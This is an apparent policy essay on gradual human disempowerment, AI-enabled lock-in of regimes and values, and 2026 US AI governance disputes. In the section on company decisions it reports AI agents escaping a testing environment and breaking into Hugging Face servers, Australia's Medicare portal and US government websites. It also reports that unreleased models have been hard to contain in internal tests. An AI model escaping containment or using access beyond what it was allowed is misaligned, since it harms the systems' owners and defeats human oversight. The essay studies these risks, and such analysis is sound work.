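*Gradual Disempowerment* explains how people might lose influence but doesn't measure how much they have lost. It proposes some measures, including AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Without figures like these, almost any new use of AI could seem to confirm the theory.

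Researchers made several attempts in 2026 to define or measure the loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have a strong influence. Scoring a country would require judging which kinds of influence matter, and the score would not show how evenly people shared that influence. The paper also distinguishes a low score from permanent disempowerment, in which people have no realistic way to recover. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that the idea still needs a clear formal definition, even within armed forces. It warns that people might miss small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

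*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most substantial data. The researchers used privacy-preserving software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a distorted view of reality, was a risk in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and health. Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, including one who said "it wasn't me".

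Moderate or severe cases became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. They also found that users gave conversations with such cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use these ratings to train their models, so training could produce advisers that people like too much to question. This makes AI advisers less likely to reliably warn people about their dependence on AI.

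The study covers one company's chatbot, looks at single conversations and mostly measures the potential for harm, since researchers can rarely see what users do next. Its definition of disempowerment also leaves out much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. For example, it doesn't count someone as disempowered if she forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation, because she can still get where she wants to go. In the advice model, this would count as a loss in what she can do alone. That loss is trivial for most drivers, but it could matter a great deal if a parliament could no longer do its work without AI.

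Neither approach would detect the problem in the budget example, where every user gets an accurate answer but the institution loses its skill. A parliament could test for that loss by asking its staff every few years to draft a budget without AI, then checking how long they took and whether members could explain the result to voters.

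## What could make a new order permanent

People who have lost power, whether to a usurper or through a slow transfer of decisions to machines, might hope to outlast the new order. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) dates the start and end of more than 1,900 regimes. It defines a regime as the rules, written or not, that determine who becomes and stays leader, so an ordinary election does not end one. About 20% of regimes broke down in 1848, a year of revolutions, compared with 1% to 5% a year in the fairly calm period between 1880 and the First World War.

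A political order or set of values is locked in when it becomes very hard to change for a very long time. A regime with a 1% risk of breakdown each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. It would have to cut the annual risk to about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. To make an order permanent, AI would have to remove almost every cause of breakdown, including the rare ones. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could do this.

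### What has ended regimes so far

Authoritarian regimes usually survive the death of their ruler. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, 2016) reports that, among all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases. According to Good Authority, coups occurred in only 6% of cases in the year of the death, compared with 32% when autocrats left in other ways. The people around a dead ruler want to keep their positions, so they have good reason to agree on a successor. Geddes, Wright and Frantz add in *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018) that a crisis is especially likely when the dead dictator had concentrated power in his own hands, as a ruler with obedient machines probably would.

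A ruler's death often changes what the regime does. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China moved towards a market economy after Mao. AI might prevent such changes by speeding up research that extends life, or by imitating the ruler. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to copy his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Longer life alone would be less effective. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because something else would remove him.

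A ruler's own side often removes him. Coups of all kinds combined were the most common way regimes ended in Djuve and colleagues' data. Coups become rarer the longer a ruler lasts. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) found that, among autocrats who had ruled for at least 20 years, 31% had died in office since the Cold War, while revolts had removed 24% and coups 10%. Automated forces and an automated economy would make both revolts and coups less likely. Even without AI, democracy followed only 24% of these rulers' departures.

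Poverty and slow growth also make regimes more likely to break down, and poverty is strongly linked to popular uprisings. AI could reduce these risks by producing growth and warning rulers about bad policies. Machines would also keep obeying during a recession, when a government might struggle to pay its soldiers.

Foreign powers have ended some regimes that seemed secure at home. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years, and the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. A country that had outgrown all the others would not face this danger. Even if no country dominated, borders might stop changing if technology made defence much easier than attack.

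Governments also change when people's beliefs change. The printing press, for example, helped to spread Protestantism. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compare with. MacAskill adds that people will be able to choose the values of the AI systems they create, and perhaps eventually those of their children. A dictator who could choose these values might not need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.

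### How machines could hold to a goal

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* that no in-depth technical report supported his claims about lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* attempts to provide the missing argument. It assumes that engineers can align AI of roughly human ability, and considers what would be feasible rather than what is likely.

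A written constitution doesn't cover questions that its drafters never considered. To preserve its founders' views more fully, an institution could have an AI system discuss thousands of hard cases with them until it could predict their answers, and then store the whole system as data. Stored data can develop errors, but the institution could correct them by comparing several copies and keeping the majority value for each digit. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong at any check, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million. These odds hold only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

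The institution also has to keep acting on the goal. AI systems that run a country must keep learning, and what they learn might change their aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system whenever a hard question arises, telling it only what it needs to know, and having it check the systems that have changed. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. The institution could also give several copies the same facts in different orders and see whether they agree. If they don't, it could choose a safe option and keep its systems away from whatever caused the disagreement.

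Finally, the institution has to survive opposition and natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it has no military or economic rival. It could then assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. If the price fell tenfold every decade, it would be less than $90 a year after 30 years. They doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space. Natural disasters would threaten the institution less than they threaten people. An asteroid that darkened the sky for years could cause famine, but machines could run on nuclear power.

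Rulers would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for the next 20, then uses those 20 to prepare for the next 40. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, and each period is twice as long as the last. After ten periods, or about 10,000 years, it would have a 35% chance of still being in power. If it also halved the risk with each new period, its chance of lasting indefinitely would be about 81%. Both cases require rulers to keep getting better at holding power, over far longer than any government has existed.

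### Rulers, institutions and values

Lock-in can apply to rulers, institutions or values, and any of these can last without the others. An immortal dictator could stay in office forever and still change his mind about how to govern. A constitution enforced by AI could remain in place while voters changed the government every few years. Values could persist without any ruler to impose them if each generation designed the next to agree with it, or if people used future technology to make their own beliefs unchangeable. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who makes himself unable to doubt. MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the survival of any particular ruler or regime.

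Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by how predictable the future becomes, because rulers who could change a society may never choose to. A feature of the future is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, people could lock in good things as well as bad ones.

AI could make a constitution's protection of rights permanent. Germany's constitution already forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and AI could enforce such a rule against a future government that ignored it. But AI enforcement would also preserve the founders' mistakes. The US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it barred any amendment to that clause until the same year. If the clause had been written without the 1808 limit and AI had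 enforced it, later generations might never have been able to remove it.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except the kinds it had approved in advance, such as those made by democratic vote. This would let people correct mistakes, but the founders would still have to decide who could vote and whether a majority could abolish voting. Leaving everything open is also risky, since a fascist movement might later win power and lock in its own values. MacAskill expects this fear to tempt even well-intentioned people to lock in theirs first.

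### Decisions that cannot wait

Superintelligent advisers might eventually answer such questions better than people can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, accepts that people should leave many problems until then. But it argues that some opportunities will disappear before the advice arrives, or before anyone is willing to follow it.

A deal between the United States and China, made before either knows which will reach superintelligence first, could make a new order permanent. They could agree that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. A fifth of a vastly richer world would pay for nearly everything a country wants, whereas the loser of an all-or-nothing race might not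 survive as an independent state.

If two countries racing to build superintelligence signed a treaty, the winner would be strong enough to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI might solve this problem, because both countries could train their automated armies to obey the treaty and let each other verify that they had done so. But the technology for verification might not be ready until the race is nearly over. In that case, the two governments would have to sign without it and trust each other until they could enforce the treaty.

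Rules for outer space could also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements by around 2027. The last significant agreement has gone almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and the next could still apply when robots can build factories on asteroids. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever claimed resources in space first could come to dominate everyone else without taking anything from them. If international law clearly prohibited this, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

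People who act early know less about what they are deciding. For travel beyond the solar system, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest avoiding this problem by temporarily banning settlement missions and deciding the permanent rules later, with help from superintelligence.

### What could still bring change

A goal can be stored perfectly and still become unclear as circumstances change. Suppose the founders tell an AI system to ensure that "the people" choose their government, and a century later most minds are digital and can copy themselves. Thousands of identical copies of the original system might all interpret "the people" in a way that would have horrified the founders. Majority voting among the copies would remove random errors, but not a mistake they all share. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. As a last resort, they suggest that an institution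 could halt philosophical and technological progress so that new questions never arise. This would be safe only if the institution had no rivals who might overtake it.

Rulers may also turn on one another before they have secured their position. In 2019, after 29 years in power, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to his chosen successor but kept much of his influence as chairman of the Security Council. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz write that the successor forced him out of that post during mass protests in January 2022. If five people used AI to take power together, each would have to worry about who could change the AI's instructions. They could program the AI to enforce an agreement among them, but each would need to be sure that the others had not tampered with the code.

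The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would meet competing alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, though that would be too late to help anyone living under it. His more practical objection is that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to pause change while people work out which values are best, and such a power might refuse to end the pause. Caplan likewise considers movement towards world government the great political danger, because it would remove the outside competition that has weakened totalitarian states.

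New technology could also upset a regime's plans. MacAskill expects surprises to become rarer as civilisation approaches the point where it has invented nearly everything it can, but nobody knows how far away that is. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A hack that would cause limited damage in a world with many separate systems might be disastrous if one system ran everything. Spare copies would not help if they all had the same flaw.

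People have often been wrong about how long a political order would last. Egorov and Sonin (2024) recall that the collapse of Soviet communism raised hopes of an "end of history", in which every country would become a democracy. The share of non-democracies fell dramatically and then stopped falling. MacAskill responds to scepticism about permanence by comparing history to a roulette ball, which also moves unpredictably until it settles. He is right that past upheaval does not guarantee more of it, especially if AI removes the causes. But the comparison assumes that history will eventually settle too, which the sceptics dispute.

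MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the long-run future, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. *Stable totalitarianism* is more sceptical about the worst case, because a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, both of which are difficult. Nobody can test a claim about what will happen over a million years. A regime that removed most, but not all, causes of breakdown could still last for centuries, which seems considerably more likely than one lasting for ever.

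## Who is deciding the course of the transition

Rulers or companies that gain too much power are easiest to stop before they have secured their position, so it matters who is making decisions about the transition now. In the United States in 2026, leaders of AI companies and the president's officials made most of these decisions. Congress had several bills before it but had not set rules for frontier models. Most of the public wanted AI progress to slow but had few ways to slow it.

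### What companies decide alone

A developer decides whether to train a model, how to test it and whether to use it internally, and outsiders usually find out later. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. In internal tests the models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

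One option under discussion is to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only products made with their help. This would stop customers from misusing the models, but Cotra argues that a company in this position could turn a lead of a few months into power over everyone else. It also would not protect outsiders from accidents. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, running on unreleased models, had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

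Companies sometimes slow down voluntarily. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, and Anthropic says it delayed training a recent model to improve security. Each company made the decision under its own policy and could reverse it the same way.

Governments also depend on the companies to tell them when something goes wrong. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites belonging to the US Department of Commerce and the country's financial regulator, which OpenAI had not noticed. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic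 and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would decide, among other things, how companies report such incidents.

### Staff who object

Employees of AI companies know more about unreleased models than outsiders do, and the companies still need them, so they ought to have more leverage than most people. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated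 with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says that talking to METR was his job.

OpenAI prevailed by using an employer's ordinary power to dismiss people. Outsiders can't judge who is right about the reason for the dismissals, because the company has not said what the researchers disclosed. It may have been protecting a legitimate secret. But a company that decides what its staff may tell an outside investigator also has considerable control over what the investigator finds.

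The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Not everyone in the industry was silenced. Mills published her article six weeks later, though she did not name her sources. Earlier warnings had achieved little. According to a New York Times report that Görgen cites, OpenAI employees told managers months before the Hugging Face break-in that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

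Staff have much more power when they act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had used their leverage to restore the person the board was supposed to oversee. A similar threat over safety could be just as effective, but only while the company cannot replace its researchers with AI.

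### A supplier that set conditions

The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic began with a contract for using the company's models on classified systems. Anthropic wanted to rule out their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. In February the department moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can lead defence contractors to stop doing business with a company. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the next day, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In August the government was still defending the designation in federal court.

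Neither side has clearly won. Anthropic kept its conditions but lost the customer, and the department quickly found another supplier. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" for the concentration of power. One company can do little to limit a government when its competitors are willing to sell. The conditions would bind the government only if every company with a good enough model insisted on them or Congress wrote them into law.

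### How a voluntary review became a licence

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began to draft an order on testing such models. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but changed his mind hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. Trump signed a weaker version in private on 2 June. The LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* describes the text as almost unchanged except that the review period fell from 90 days to 30. On this account, the officials who wanted more safety testing largely beat Sacks's side of the administration.

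Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence.

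Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that made it withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this was an "is informed" letter, which lets officials tell one company, confidentially and without warning, that it now needs a licence to export something. Officials cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States on temporary visas. Anthropic shut out its American customers too, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

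The legal basis for the restrictions was doubtful. Export law treats giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if the foreigner receives the technology itself. Fable's users receive its answers, but never see its code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The department could argue that a foreign company might copy the model by distillation, but its own rules exempt programs in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from them to the original code. A customer sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the restrictions a week later, far sooner than a court would normally decide such a case.

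The executive branch had used a letter to get its way, but soon a request was enough. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and Altman said the government had asked for this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but it may also have been influenced by what had just happened to Anthropic.

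These delays were short, at 18 days for Anthropic's models and 12 for OpenAI's. The precedent may be more important, because companies now expect to need approval and don't know how to earn it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that even the administration doesn't seem to know what safety standards would satisfy it. In early August officials reportedly completed the framework the order called for, but they did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the legal site Lawfare, points out that the public still can't tell which models the framework covers, or whether companies may also share models with foreign governments.

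The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the letter apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone could get around the model's safeguards. If a model could help criminals attack hospitals or power grids, waiting months for Congress would be dangerous. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that withdrawing Mythos may have been legitimate. But the government had no formal test or published threshold, and it was already in a dispute with the company. Transformer concludes that outsiders can't easily tell a safety decision from a punishment.

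No published rules govern this power, so a president could abuse it without breaking any. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the Democrats, or delaying one company's model while approving a competitor's. It has no evidence that either has happened. The James Madison Institute notes that whoever wins the next election will inherit the power.

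*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm Stratfor, warns that limiting releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Two short delays are unlikely to have had much of either effect, but repeated, unpredictable delays could. The industry had bet heavily on Trump's light approach to regulation, yet even some people within it began to miss President Biden's rules, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

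### A promise that nobody can enforce

At the White House on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed an accord that he called "morally binding". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Some of the companies were already doing parts of this.

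The accord is not legally enforceable, and no public authority receives the auditors' reports, so a board that reads a bad report can ignore it. The companies therefore got what they wanted from the meeting, a promise instead of a law, although the text leaves open making the promise law later. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke the accord but did not describe any.

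Trump also promised that day that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Three months earlier, his administration had held back two companies' models. The accord left that power in place, so companies have reason to ask permission despite the public promise. Published rules, even strict ones, would give the president less power over companies than this arrangement does, because he would have to follow the rules too.

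### Congress and the courts

Congress could change all of this. It can amend the 2018 law that gives the Commerce Department its power over exports, demand documents, hold hearings and refuse to fund programmes. By August several senators had written to the administration asking about its secret framework.

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a new federal department. It has not become law, and if both chambers passed it, Trump would probably veto it. Overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In November Casar named a narrower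 ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the step that matters most to Cotra's argument about leads, but it would be hard to define because programmers at the leading companies already use AI for most of their code.

Private plaintiffs have asked the courts for opposite things. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued largely the same companies, and Meta, to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the leaders'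 own warnings about the danger to humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

Even if the subscribers' suit fails, it could discourage AI companies from agreeing to slow down. Competition law exists partly to keep economic power divided, and it treats an agreement between rivals to produce less as a way to cheat customers. An agreement to train models more slowly can look similar. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought they didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what was allowed. Until regulators do, a cautious company lawyer has a reason to advise against the kind of pact that Pachocki of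 OpenAI has proposed.

The nonprofits face a harder task, because a judge would have to use a general law about business conduct to halt an industry. If the suit gets far enough, it may still force companies to hand over internal documents. Those could be more useful than the ruling, because so much of what outsiders know comes from leaks.

### What the public can withhold

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI is moving too fast and 8% said it is moving too slowly. Majorities of both parties said it is moving too fast. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In one of these, a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

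Opinions like these don't stop a company from training a model. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent, and nobody has formally asked for that consent. A voter can support a candidate who favours a slowdown, but her one vote also has to cover prices, immigration and everything else. A poll that asks her opinion of AI doesn't show whether she would change her vote over it. A customer who cancels one chatbot will usually move to another, which hurts one company without slowing the industry.

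People have more leverage over land and electricity. A data centre needs a site, a power supply and usually a local permit, and residents in many places have fought to stop data centres from getting them. In March seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to pay for the electricity their data centres use, so that household bills would not rise. The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge* notes that nobody can enforce this pledge either, and that critics doubt whether anyone can build new power plants fast enough. Trump said that executives at the September meeting also agreed to give more money to local schools or to reduce energy costs.

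Local opposition to data centres has so far been the most effective kind of public pressure. It has won people promises of money, but no say in what the companies train or whom the models serve. This is a small-scale version of the bargain that Hadshar worries about, in which people get higher payments but no influence. Residents could use the same leverage to ask for something else. A state could, for example, refuse new data centres until companies accepted inspections, though a company could respond by building elsewhere. Trump has already suggested that opposition would push data centres overseas.

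A few states have passed their own laws on frontier AI, so voters may find it easier to influence a governor than a president.

### One owner or several

Sam Altman has told OpenAI staff that the race to superintelligence could end in three ways, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The leading laboratories could be overseen by an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, they could merge into a single international project, or one company could use self-improving AI to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman reportedly prefers the inspectorate and called victory by one company "terrible". He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

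Altman's list leaves out nationalisation, in which a government takes over its country's AI companies. The US government can now delay a model's release, but the companies decide how to train it and can turn down work, as Anthropic did. Nationalisation would give the government control of those decisions too. Officials could decide what the models refuse to do, and anyone who objected would have to persuade Congress, the courts or the project's own staff. Nationalisation would also strengthen the head of government, whose involvement accounts for most of the risk in nonplus's estimate.

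The case for a government takeover of AI development is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. A government could also slow development without worrying about a domestic rival, and could better protect the models from theft. How accountable its control would be depends largely on how it took over. When Congress put atomic energy under public ownership in 1946, it chose a civilian commission to run the programme and set up a committee of its own members to oversee it. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills on his own authority to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. A president who wanted control of AI might avoid such a ruling by leaving the companies in private hands and using export controls to pressure them.

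A rough calculation shows why people who agree about the dangers can disagree about how many projects there should be. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI in a way that nobody else can undo. The risk is then 5% with one project and about 14% with three independent projects. Now suppose each project also has a 5% chance of trying to seize power, and that rivals with similar AI would stop four out of five attempts. The risk of a successful seizure is then 5% with one project, which has no rivals to stop it, and about 3% with three.

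A single project has a lower total risk from the two dangers, about 10% against 17%. But whoever ran the only project would be in a much better position to seize power, and might be more tempted to try. If that raised the chance of an attempt from 5% to about 12%, the two arrangements would be equally dangerous. The figures are invented, and real projects would share methods and therefore mistakes. Still, the example shows that extra projects reduce the dangers that a rival can stop, but increase those where one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

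If Mills's sources are right that the companies' best models are already hard to contain, the argument for fewer and slower projects is stronger than it was a year ago. But nationalisation on present terms would give the models to an executive branch that regulates through secret letters and unpublished frameworks. Having several companies work under published rules seems better, at least until Congress has shown it can supervise a single project.

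An international project would spread control among governments, which appeals to anyone who fears both a dictator and an accident. Altman's model is CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. CERN's members cooperate easily because they publish what they find and no country gains a military advantage from it. The closer precedent is the 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. The government of any country hosting a joint project's data centres could also seize them.

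Governments would give up less under an inspectorate, since each country would keep its own projects. Inspections could make each project less likely to fail or to hide what it was doing, though they would not reduce the number of projects. But a government can expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002. Trump's attitude is a problem for either plan. In September he described the contest with China as a race with no second place, and asked why he would want to cooperate when the United States was ahead. The two governments have agreed only to hold talks and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

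### Whether the forecast serves the forecasters

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence is itself a source of power. He observes that the people who warn most loudly about these systems are also building them. If the public believes that a godlike machine is coming and that only a few experts understand it, those experts become indispensable. They can then ask for huge investments, light regulation and the authority to make decisions for everyone else. Meanwhile, he argues, the public stops discussing warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm controls, or people living where automated weapons choose targets.

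A claim can be true even if it benefits the company making it, so it makes sense to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. There is far more of that evidence now than when O'Sullivan wrote in December 2025. Independent mathematicians checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Transluce found break-ins that OpenAI had missed, and the employees who spoke to Mills warned against releasing products that would earn their companies money.

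The warnings have not reliably led to light regulation either. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos prompted the June order, and the government then took the company's best models off the market. But O'Sullivan is right about access. Görgen reports that Amodei had dinner alone with Trump two days before the accord, and the next day gave the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. The other guests at the White House lunch were executives and investors. Legislators need to hear what people who build a dangerous technology know, but they also need to hear what people who expect to lose their jobs to it know.

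His complaint about present harms is a weaker objection than it seems. A warehouse worker who can't question the software that directs her has the same problem, on a smaller scale, as a citizen who can't question an automated state. Rules giving people a right to an explanation and a human decision would help both. But attention and money are limited, and a government that focuses only on frontier models may neglect the worker.

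The claim that superintelligence is inevitable deserves more suspicion than the claim that it is dangerous, because believing that it is inevitable helps make it so. If every company is sure that a rival will build it anyway, none has a reason to stop. Altman's instruction not to lose ground and Trump's talk of a race both follow this logic. The competition is real, and one company that stopped alone might change very little. But in June the US government removed two of the world's most advanced models from the market with a single letter, although it has not tried to stop a company from training such a model.

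## Whether institutions can keep pace, and proposals for keeping power divided

AI may change a great deal while a law is being written. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. At that rate, a bill that takes two years to become law would span two decades of progress at the old pace. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years, so voters would get only one chance to replace its members for every twenty years' worth of progress.

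Nobody has yet measured progress that fast. METR found roughly twice the old pace at Anthropic this autumn, and at that rate the same bill would span what used to be four years of change.

### Three state laws

California took about two years to put a frontier AI law into effect. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill in February 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and a weaker successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year and a half after it first passed the legislature.

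AI changed considerably over that period. In early 2025, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier) cited a model that could solve 49% of a set of real programming tasks as a sign of early promise. By June 2026, with New York's law still six months from taking effect, AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits do not start until 2028. If progress ran at ten times the old pace, about fifteen years' worth would occur between the governor's signature and the first audit.

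The California and New York laws both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death, while New York allows 72 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If AI progress became ten times faster, 15 days would be equivalent to five months at the old pace, and 72 hours to one month. New York's reports must also state whether an incident involved a company's internal use of a model, as described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This is valuable when companies have not released their most powerful models.

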